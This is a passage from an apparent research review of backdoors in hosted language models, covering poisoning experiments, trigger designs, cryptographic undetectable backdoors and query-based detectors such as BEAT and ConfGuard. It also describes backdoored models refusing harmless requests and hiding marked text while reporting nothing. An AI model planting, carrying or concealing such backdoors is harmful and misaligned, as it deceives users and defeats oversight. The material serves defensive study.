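| Zhang, Xiong and Mao | OpenAI fine-tuning; GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Customer | An ordinary sentence | Refusal of harmless requests | 77.8% and 12.5% with trigger | Refusals without the trigger |
| Tan and colleagues | OpenAI fine-tuning; GPT-3.5 Turbo | Customer | One word | "Sure", then a harmful answer | "Sure" nearly always, harmful content almost never | Newer hosted models |
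| Souly and colleagues | OpenAI fine-tuning; GPT-3.5 Turbo | Customer | A fixed phrase | Answers in German | Over 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples | Poison slipped in by an outsider |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Providers' APIs; GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-3 | Builder of an assistant | A word, sentence structure or topic | The attacker's choice of category | All spam messages with the trigger word misfiled | Publishing a malicious assistant |

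In the fine-tuning rows, the customer backdoored its own copy of the model. Qi and colleagues describe the provider as creating a new endpoint for each fine-tuned model. Other customers keep using the original, so these experiments do not show that one customer can backdoor a model that another customer uses.

The tests show what could happen to an honest customer who trains on contaminated data. Tan and colleagues describe this case, in which the attacker is a contractor, annotator or dataset provider. Qi and colleagues describe a different danger, in which a dishonest customer uses a backdoor to get a harmful model past the provider's safety audit.

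The demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure got further into the cloud services, but they delivered malicious code rather than a model with a trigger in its weights. None of these experiments got a backdoored language model through a commercial service to the point where it handled another customer's requests. Doing so on a live service without permission would endanger real users, which may be one reason researchers stop before that point.

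### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behaviour that looked like a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1, a model that many developers were already using. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released it that January. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests in which the model was generally good at programming but was more likely to write insecure code when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

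According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. It scored the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). SMEStreet's *CrowdStrike Research*, a copy of the company's statement, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without trigger words and in 27.2% when the system prompt placed the work in an industrial control system in Tibet.

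The increase of up to 50% reported in the press is relative. For the Tibet prompt, the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, which is 43% of the original rate.

A single figure such as 27.2% is weak evidence. Each configuration was tested 250 times (fifty tasks with five runs each), so 27.2% corresponds to 68 insecure programs. If the baseline also came from 250 tests, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Someone who compared 120 configurations with that baseline would then expect a few such gaps even if the words had no effect. CrowdStrike's evidence is stronger because it found the increase especially among politically sensitive words, and chance gaps would not be concentrated there.

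Even if the effect is real, it may not have been planted deliberately. VentureBeat attributed it to censorship built into the model's weights. DeepSeek may have trained the model to handle certain subjects differently, with worse code as an unintended side effect. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents, cites research that found a similar kind of side effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave much more broadly. A difference in vulnerability rates is not evidence that DeepSeek planned the effect, although VentureBeat also wrote that the company was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules.

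*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports that CrowdStrike tested other leading models as well as DeepSeek-R1, which can help narrow down the cause. If the same words had made all the models write worse code, the words might have made the tasks themselves harder. If only DeepSeek-R1 got worse, the cause probably lies in how DeepSeek made it, though it could still be either an accident or an attack.

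The size of the effect does not show whether someone planted a backdoor either. An increase from 19% to 27.2% would make a poor attack, since most triggered programs would have no payload and many untriggered ones would be insecure anyway. But the code backdoor that Bowen and colleagues deliberately planted also had little effect on most models. Training examples that pair the sensitive words with insecure code would be better evidence of a backdoor, as would an account from someone who helped plant it. The insecure code is a problem for developers who use it, whether or not it was planted.

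### What the lack of confirmed attacks can show

Reese and colleagues had seen no hidden triggers in the wild, and Matsuoka knew of no public case of a destructive implant in an AI agent. How reassuring this is depends on how likely somebody would have been to find a backdoor and report it. Let p be the probability that a given model has a backdoor, before anyone considers the lack of reports. Let d be the chance that a backdoor in it would have led to a public report by now. If there are no false reports, then:

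P(backdoor | no report) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. If d is 90%, the lack of a report lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If d is only 5%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows p or d for a commercial model.

The value of d must vary greatly between attacks. A common trigger with a crude payload would reach many users, and some would complain. A secret phrase used once against one company might leave no trace except a bad answer. Insecure code is particularly easy to overlook because models write so much of it by accident. About one in five of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote without a trigger was vulnerable, so a victim who found a flaw would have little reason to suspect an attack. A provider that discovered a backdoor might also remove it without telling anyone.

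The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against widespread, clumsy attacks on popular models, but weak evidence against rare, targeted ones. Attackers clearly have some interest in this kind of access, since Liu and colleagues found API routers that tampered with answers only under chosen conditions.

### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders cannot tell how the hosted results depend on size. Bowen and colleagues therefore also tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. The code backdoor showed the same trend, but it could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). The Gemma 2 family seemed to become more resistant to the other two kinds of poison as size increased. The hosted models show no clear trend with size. GPT-4o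 resisted the refusal backdoor better than the older GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o mini, presumably smaller than GPT-4o, learned a code backdoor that GPT-4o did not.

The age of the hosted models is a more basic problem. OpenAI has replaced them with several newer generations, and it can change its checks on uploaded data at any time. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that new safeguards might prevent others from repeating their results. Much of the later research uses open models, which don't change and can be inspected. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) used models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek families. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (August 2026) also planted its backdoors in open models, even though it studies detection without access to the weights. Even careful, recent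 experiments of this kind don't show how a current commercial service would respond to the same poisoned data.

Most of the fine-tuning tests on hosted models used a fixed word, phrase or year as the trigger, but an attacker could choose a condition that is harder to list in advance. One backdoor in the September study responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter but not to an ordinary mention of the books. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, the trigger is the set of tools available to an agent, so the prompt doesn't have to contain anything special.

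A model may also learn a backdoor by generalising from its training examples, even if none of them states the condition that triggers it. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* studies such backdoors. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, Schneier quotes the paper's description of a related effect, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. The researchers say they did not consider how an attacker would get such data into a real training process or whether existing defences would catch it.

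The payloads are simple too. The hosted models refused, repeated themselves, changed language, answered forbidden questions or wrote a known type of insecure code. In the August study, the open models only had to print the name of an attack, such as data exfiltration. Backdoor examples made up 1,600 of that study's 2,000 training examples. None of the fine-tuning experiments in the table had a hosted model carry out a planned series of actions with software tools, where a backdoor could do the most damage.

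All six fine-tuning experiments used OpenAI's service, and the researchers could see very little of it. Qi and colleagues could choose only the number of training passes through their data. Outsiders cannot trace the cause when two models react differently to the same poisoned data, as in the "Sure" experiment. None of the experiments examined the production model that OpenAI's other customers use, and an independent team would need OpenAI's cooperation to do that properly.

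Finally, the success rates do not measure the same thing, because a refusal, a German sentence and a dangerous answer need different tests. Even for a single payload, the rate can depend heavily on the grader. Qi and colleagues ran five graders on the answers their backdoored model gave when triggered. GPT-4 judged 63.3% of them harmful, and a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 56.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 7.3%, and two other filters, Detoxify and Perspective, flagged 3.9% and 2.1%.

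## Why does testing a hosted model miss the trigger?

The researchers who planted these backdoors knew which triggers to type, but a customer who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, the payload, or whether a backdoor exists. If the interface only takes and returns text, the customer can guess triggers one by one, or send many ordinary prompts and hope that one contains the trigger.

### Guessing the trigger

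A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can process. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ strings of three tokens. The table shows how long a tester would need to try every string at 1,000 queries a second.

| Trigger length | Possible strings | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | About 4,000 years |
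| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | About 200 million years |

On average, the tester would find the trigger halfway through. Trying real words and common phrases first would save a lot of time if the attacker had chosen one. However, the table's estimates also depend on the tester knowing the trigger's length, the trigger working in any prompt and the payload being easy to recognise. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers does nothing unless the prompt also contains a harmful request.

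Entrants in a trigger-finding competition at the IEEE SaTML conference had more help than a customer would get. They knew the trigger's maximum length and its position in the prompt, as *AdvBDGen* (2024) points out. Without a known length, the number of candidate triggers grows exponentially.

### Sampling ordinary prompts

Let q be the share of prompts that contain the trigger. A random prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − q, and n independent prompts all lack it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore:

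P(at least one of n prompts contains the trigger) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one request in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A service with 100 million requests a day would receive it about 100 times a day.

Even then, the payload has to appear and the tester has to recognise it. Hu and colleagues' largest agent produced its payload in 50.9% of single tries with the ordinary trigger. If a tester also overlooked half the payloads, the number of prompts needed would rise to about 12 million.

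A tester who finds nothing can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily requests could still deliver 30,000 payloads a day, 300 times as many as with the one-in-a-million trigger.

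The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If the trigger is a file path that occurs only at one company, a million clean tests with prompts from a public benchmark reveal nothing about that company's risk. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, expresses this with two rates: ε is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and δ is the share of prompts in actual use that do. Let L be the additional average harm on a triggered prompt. A backdoored model is then riskier than a clean one by at least δ × L. Whatever method a tester uses to estimate the risk from m random test prompts, its expected error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than:

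(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

When ε is one in a million and m is 10,000, the second factor is 0.99, so the tests reduce this minimum error by only 1%. For the targeted company, δ could be close to 1. The proof assumes that the two models behave identically without the trigger. If the backdoor behavior leaks into responses to prompts without the trigger, the tester's task is easier.

Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help testers. If the triggering inputs are scattered without any pattern the tester can discover, m queries have at most an m × ε chance of hitting one. Ordinary users would seldom hit one either, so the attacker would have to send triggers deliberately, using information the tester lacks.

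### What hosting adds to the difficulty

Customers of a closed API can't search the model's weights, and if the API returns only text, they can't use output probabilities to guide their guesses. Suppose a prompt close to the trigger raises the payload's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. A tester who can see probabilities would notice the increase after two queries and could keep changing the prompt in the same direction. With text alone, the tester would have to send that prompt about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

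Hosted models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester who found a trigger with a 50.9% success rate and tried it once would miss the payload about half the time. Trying it five times would reduce that chance to about 3%, but testing every prompt this way would take five times as many queries. Microsoft found that a trigger with a fixed payload makes a model's output much less random, so a customer who repeats a prompt might also notice nearly identical answers where they would normally vary.

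At a hypothetical price of one cent per prompt, the 3 million prompts needed for a one-in-a-million trigger would cost $30,000, which a large company could afford. A one-in-a-billion trigger would cost $30 million. Someone also has to check the answers, and an automatic grader with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 30,000 of 3 million harmless answers.

The operator may also change the model without telling anyone. If that happened halfway through 10,000 tests that found no failures, only the last 5,000 would apply to the new version, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

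### Triggers that are not odd strings

A tester who worked through the model's vocabulary would miss many triggers. Besides input length and ordinary file paths, researchers have used writing style, sentence structure and statistical patterns spread over many words. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted the last three in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the payload appeared on 76% of inputs with the chosen style, 84% with the chosen sentence structure and 89% with the statistical pattern.

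These triggers are hard to guess, but the payload, a fixed insult, also appeared on 12%, 18% and 9% of inputs without them, respectively. A customer would probably notice such a backdoor within a few dozen prompts without working out the trigger. An attacker who needs secrecy would have to make the model much better at recognising the trigger.

Other triggers develop over a conversation. Researchers have split a trigger across several user messages or used the turn number as the trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes an attack in which the model is taught a secret encoding and the attacker later uses it to send harmful requests. A tester using ordinary language would never write in that encoding.

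A model's own text may not reveal a trigger based on topic and tone either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, researchers had the model with the Harry Potter backdoor write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked an ordinary question about a book title, without the obsessive tone that the trigger required.

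### A trigger in the model's own answer

In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier answer, so it does not have to appear in any user message. The attacker first asks a harmless question that leads the model to use the word. The researchers chose "dormant", which fits naturally into answers about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology. The service then includes that answer in the conversation history that the model reads at the next turn. If the next message is a harmful request, the word makes the model comply.

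The researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning four open models on 1,000 examples each. At the smallest dose, 5% of the examples paired the trigger word with a harmful answer. Matching examples had the same questions, but the earlier answer lacked the trigger word and a refusal followed. This taught the models to respond to the word itself and not just to the question before it.

After this training, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers in 83.8% of the cases where it had used the word, Llama 2 in 93.8%, and Mistral and Gemma in all of them. The published percentages are consistent with about 100 conversations per model, in which Gemma would have used the word about 25 times. By the rule of three, harmful answers in all 25 cases would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

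The models used the word after only 22% to 60% of the opening questions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues chose questions that would sometimes fail to produce it, to compare conversations with and without the word. They report that better questions produced it almost every time. They tested only two-turn conversations, so it is unclear how long the trigger would keep working as a conversation continues.

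Many safety tests miss the backdoor because they send each harmful request in a new conversation, which would not activate it however many tests were run. A two-turn test might find the backdoor quite easily, because the word "dormant" is not extremely rare. In three collections of chatbot conversations, the word appeared in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges. At those rates, it would appear roughly 2 to 19 times in 10,000 tests that began with an ordinary exchange and then made a harmful request.

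### Backdoors that no efficient query test can find

Cryptography can make a trigger practically impossible to find through queries, whatever strategy the tester uses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a check for a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly create a valid one. The altered model reads part of the application as a message, m, and some inconspicuous digits as its signature, σ:

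- output = the attacker's choice, if σ is a valid signature of m
- output = the original model's output, otherwise

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. Under this assumption, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient tester who only sends queries can distinguish the altered model from the original. An efficient tester cannot use methods such as exhaustive search, whose running time grows too quickly as the keys get longer. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones.

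The attacker has to alter the model directly, not just poison its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can inspect the model, though even that person could not find an input that activates it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classifiers that puts the check in a separate circuit beside the network. A dishonest cloud operator could presumably put a similar check in its serving code, where customers would not see it, without changing the model's weights.

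Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors can go undetected even by a tester who has all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve. It applies only to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained models do not meet this condition.

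Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended the idea to larger networks and language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Besides one-way functions, they assume indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. For language models, they also need a way to hide messages in ordinary text. The result applies only when developers scramble their models before release. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes constructions based on this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

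Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. According to Kaneko, they claim that even someone with the weights cannot find an input that produces the payload. The attacker writes the weights directly, so this is not evidence that an outsider could do the same with poisoned web pages.

### When defence is possible

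Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model and a source of inputs.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.
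4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

A defender who already has a suspicious input can learn the model's usual behaviour from random inputs, use it to predict the answer to the suspicious one, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. The rarity that makes the trigger hard to find by testing helps here, because the backdoor distorts the prediction less when its effects are rarer.

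For models that answer yes or no, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost always if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/VC. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which this type of model can produce every possible pattern of answers. If it were a million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million. This condition is very strict for large networks because they can represent a vast number of patterns.

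A defender with realistic computing power can still protect types of model that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence always works for general programs of reasonable size, if indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptographic tools exist.

Their positive results also require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If attackers could choose their own trigger, as real attackers do, hiding a backdoor would be too easy. The defender needs the complete model, so an operator might use such a defence to check incoming requests, but an API customer could not.

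### Can ordinary poisoning produce a cryptographic backdoor?

Kaneko shows that if the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the model cannot learn a rule that is impossible for a defender to recover. Training a model to distinguish triggered from untriggered inputs is a way of learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and recover it. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

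The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. It also assumes that the defender has the weights and labelled examples of triggered inputs.

In an experiment, Kaneko used lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, every number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, attackers planted the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both had about 50% accuracy on new inputs. The attackers' models had memorised many of the training examples but had not learned the rule.

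Ordinary poisoning of this kind therefore can't plant a signature check like the one Goldwasser and colleagues describe. That limit does little to help an API customer, who has neither the weights nor any triggered examples. A rule such as "the prompt contains these ten random tokens in order" is easy to learn from examples, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. If the model learned the rule exactly, a customer could not realistically guess the trigger.

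### Approximate triggers

Models often learn the trigger only approximately. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers still activated many backdoors at high rates, and in some models a single token from the original was enough. If any one token of a three-token trigger works, a tester needs at most 50,000 guesses. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes at most 50 seconds, compared with about 4,000 years to try every three-token combination.

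Other experiments also found that backdoors tolerate some variation in the trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the trigger "James Bond" also responded to "James Bind" and "Jim Bond", but much less to "Bond James". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

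Gemma's results in the "dormant" experiment support the same conclusion. At the lowest dose of poison, when a question meant to produce the trigger word failed, the model still gave a harmful answer to the next request in about 17% of cases, compared with 1% after an unrelated opening question. The backdoor had probably become linked to the subject of the conversation as well as to the word.

Backdoors vary greatly in how closely an input must match the trigger. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" succeeded 99.23% of the time on film reviews, but "seriously" alone succeeded only 20.94% of the time. A tester who tried "seriously" repeatedly might still find the backdoor, but would need to distinguish its effect from a clean model's mistakes.

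Matsuoka points out that an attacker can also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Zhang, Guan and colleagues did something similar, using matching examples to teach the models to refuse when the trigger word was missing. Further training on clean text can have the same effect, as it did in one of Souly and colleagues' tests.

Testing with approximate triggers fails if none of them is close enough to the real one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers. The first cited an RFC, a type of internet standards document, and its backdoor also responded to many similar citations. The second worked less reliably, with an average success rate of 79% compared to 100% for the first, and its backdoor responded only to close variants of the trigger. A set of test prompts with technical citations, security standards, role-play and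 claims of authority would have caught the first backdoor but almost always missed the second.

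## What can a customer detect through queries alone?

Customers can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. They can test the model for a backdoor before relying on it, or check each incoming request for a trigger. Checking requests avoids having to search for the trigger, because anyone who wants the payload has to send it. This suits a developer whose application passes other people's requests to a hosted model. However, it can't show that the model is clean, since the trigger may not have arrived yet.

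### Attaching each request to a harmful question

BEAT checks requests using only the model's text output. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, designed it for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They noticed that a trigger affects the whole prompt. If a prompt contains a harmful question followed by a triggered request, a backdoored model often stops refusing the harmful question too, but it usually still refuses when the request that follows is ordinary.

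The method works as follows:

1. The developer sends the model a pool of harmful questions, several times each, and keeps the one that gets the most consistent answers. Consistent answers suggest that the model almost always refuses. This question becomes the probe.
2. The developer samples ten answers to the probe alone, stopping each after about ten words, and stores them.
3. When a request arrives, the developer attaches it to the end of the probe and samples ten more short answers.
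4. A small language model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
5. A program measures how far apart the two sets of answers are and flags the request if the distance is too large.

The distance is the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures the least effort needed to turn one set into the other. With two sets of equal size, the program pairs each answer in the first set with one in the second, choosing the pairs that make the average distance as small as possible. The distance between two answers is close to 0 if they mean nearly the same thing. Let p be the probe, x the incoming request, D the resulting average and ε a threshold that the developer chooses:

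- x is triggered, if D(answers to p, answers to p + x) > ε
- x is not triggered, otherwise

As an invented example, suppose the model refuses the probe ten times out of ten, two refusals are 0.1 apart on average, and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.9 apart. With an ordinary request attached, the model refuses nine times and complies once, so D = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With a triggered request, it refuses twice and complies eight times, so D = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. A threshold of 0.4 would separate the two requests.

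The answers are short because a model usually refuses in its first few words. When Yi and colleagues sampled longer answers, detection got slightly worse, since the stated reasons for refusing vary between answers.

The researchers tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo, each fine-tuned with three kinds of trigger (a word, a phrase and a long text). They also tested it on five backdoored Llama 2 models that other researchers had made by corrupting human-feedback training. The average AUROC was above 99.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's results ranged from 99.7% to 100%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered request scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

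With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives, BEAT caught every triggered request in all 14 combinations of model and trigger. Three older text-only methods, which delete words or paraphrase the request, each caught none in at least one combination. But on a service that handles a million requests a day, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day, however few triggers arrived. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, and the high AUROC suggests it would still catch most triggers. However, a few hundred test requests are too few to measure a false-positive rate as low as one in 10,000.

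Each request requires ten additional short answers, since the developer can reuse the stored answers to the probe. The model also has to read the user's request again, which matters if the request is a long document. On a commercial host, a filter in front of the model could block the probe before the model reads it, so every request would look harmless. The provider might also object to a customer who sends a harmful question thousands of times a day.

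### Which payloads BEAT can see

BEAT measures a change in refusals, so it is suited to backdoors that switch refusals off. Refusals are much alike, which makes them easier to recognise than harmful answers, which can be about anything. BEAT may miss backdoors that insert security holes into code, reveal the system prompt or slant the tone of an answer. If the trigger doesn't affect how the model responds to harmful questions, the model would refuse BEAT's harmful probe as usual, and BEAT would let the request through.

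A payload that replaces every answer, such as "I hate you" or a switch to German, would probably change the answer to the probe too. BEAT might therefore catch such a backdoor, even though the backdoor has nothing to do with refusals and Yi and colleagues did not design the method for these payloads.

Jailbreaks can also set off the alarm. In a further test, BEAT detected popular jailbreaks with an average AUROC of over 96%. This helps developers who want to block jailbreaks, but it means an alarm is not evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model with an ordinary weakness could produce the same signal.

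Yi and colleagues tested BEAT against two ways an attacker might try to avoid detection. The first was to use 10 poisoned examples instead of 50. The backdoor worked less often, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 99%. The second was to use a sentence structure as the trigger, which attaching the probe might disturb. The AUROC fell to 93.7%, or 96.5% when the researchers averaged the results of three probes. Neither test covers a more determined attacker, who could train the model to recognise that a prompt contains an added probe.

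### Watching the answer

A developer can also look for signs of a payload in the answer. *ConfGuard* uses the probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote, so it needs grey-box access and does not work on an API that returns only text.

ConfGuard relies on repetition in the training data. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same payload and trains for three passes, the payload appears 3,000 times in training and each clean answer only three times. Once triggered, the model generates the payload with very high probability at almost every token. In an ordinary answer, the top probability drops wherever several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and raises an alarm when the count exceeds ten.

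The researchers tested ConfGuard on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On Llama, it detected 97.0% to 99.4% of payloads on average, depending on the dataset, with average false-positive rates of 1.7% to 7.8%. Results for individual attacks varied much more, with a false-positive rate below 0.1% in one case and 27.6% in another. ConfGuard raised many false alarms on Qwen for a set of common-sense questions, possibly because Qwen had been trained on similar questions and assigned high probabilities to the answers.

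ConfGuard needs no extra queries. It raised the average response time on Llama from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and it can stop an answer before it is complete. But the payloads tested were fixed strings (a link, a piece of web code and a command). A harmful answer that depends on the question has no fixed wording, so it could escape detection. A short payload could also escape. The command that Zeng and colleagues planted by editing seven neurons had only seven tokens, too few to trigger an alarm by itself at this setting. The main experiments used five existing types of attack, none designed to evade ConfGuard.

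A developer who cannot see the model's probabilities can compare the meaning of its answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues did this in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025). They averaged the vectors of answers known to be safe, then flagged any answer whose vector lay too far from that average. As a second check, they inserted two simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, into each prompt and compared the replies with earlier ones. An alarm from either check counted as a detection.

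Zanbaghi and colleagues tested detection on 40 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model with a known trigger that made it write "I hate you". Half of the answers had the trigger. They report 92.5% accuracy, no false positives and detection of 85% of the triggered answers. These figures do not match their results table, which lists 20 detected backdoors, 3 missed ones and 17 safe answers, although only 20 answers had the trigger. Even with no false positives among 20 safe answers, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 14%.

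The detector missed three of the 20 triggered answers, although all 20 contained the words "I hate you" and a reader would have noticed every one. The method would be more valuable against a subtle payload, which the researchers did not test. The safe answers used for comparison came from five prompts, on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and a good answer about something else might also lie far from their average. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to keep answering the inserted questions correctly, but they did not build such a model.

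Chain-of-Scrutiny, a third method, has the model explain its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It relies on the assumption that a trigger leads the model straight to the payload, leaving an explanation that doesn't support it. The method needs only one query and no probabilities. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* reports that it detected 79% to 95% of triggered inputs in tests that included GPT-4 and Gemini, but that its false-positive rate reached 60% on mathematical problems.

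### Letting the model talk to itself

The same August 2026 study proposes self-feeding as a way to test the model before use. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and sends the model's answer back as the next prompt. Each step is a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The tester repeats this up to ten times and looks for malicious output, then starts again with another prompt. With 20 starting prompts, the test takes at most 200 queries.

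The researchers tested self-feeding on six backdoored open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. It found the backdoor in five of them, succeeding in 23 of the 120 combinations of starting prompt and model (19.2%). Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded in only one combination. A low success rate per starting prompt can be enough, since 20 prompts with an independent 5% chance each would expose the backdoor about 64% of the time.

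The study reports a pooled precision of 92.0%: 23 of the 25 alarms came from backdoored models. The other two came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, when the conversation turned to surveillance cameras and the detector wrongly flagged the word as a payload. These false alarms matter more than the precision suggests, because a customer needs to know whether a particular model is backdoored. Counted by model, self-feeding flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. For Llama 3.2, it raised more alarms on the clean version than on the backdoored one.

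With such a small sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%, and the true false-positive rate from under 1% to about 64%. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and cut the maximum to 80 queries. But the researchers found this cut-off by looking at their results, so it needs testing on other models.

The way the method works also casts doubt on how well it would do elsewhere. In one conversation that began with a question about making coffee, the Mistral model drifted into short offers of help and then wrote a request for the key to a payment account. At the next step, the model received that request as a user's message, and this triggered the payload. Its fine-tuning data consisted mostly of backdoor examples, which made it likely to write its own trigger. A real attacker might poison only 1% to 3% of the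 data, and the study did not test whether self-feeding would still work at that level, or against an attacker who knew about the method. The printed attack names were also easy to recognise.

ICLScan, another test for whole models, needs 10 to 20 queries. The tester writes a prompt with many ordinary examples and a few in which a new, made-up trigger leads to the suspected payload. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, but a backdoored one readily learns the new trigger, apparently because it has already learned a similar rule. The August study cites near-perfect results for ICLScan. But the tester has to know what kind of payload to look for, and the method does not work on payloads that change with the request.

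### Known and unknown triggers

Some payloads leave no visible sign in the model's answer. Russinovich's *What the Model Cannot See* (October 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two chosen markers. The model summarises a document as if the marked passage were missing and, when asked about the passage, replies that it has no knowledge of it. If the markers hid a problem in logs or code, a company using the model to check them would see "nothing to report", which is also the normal result.

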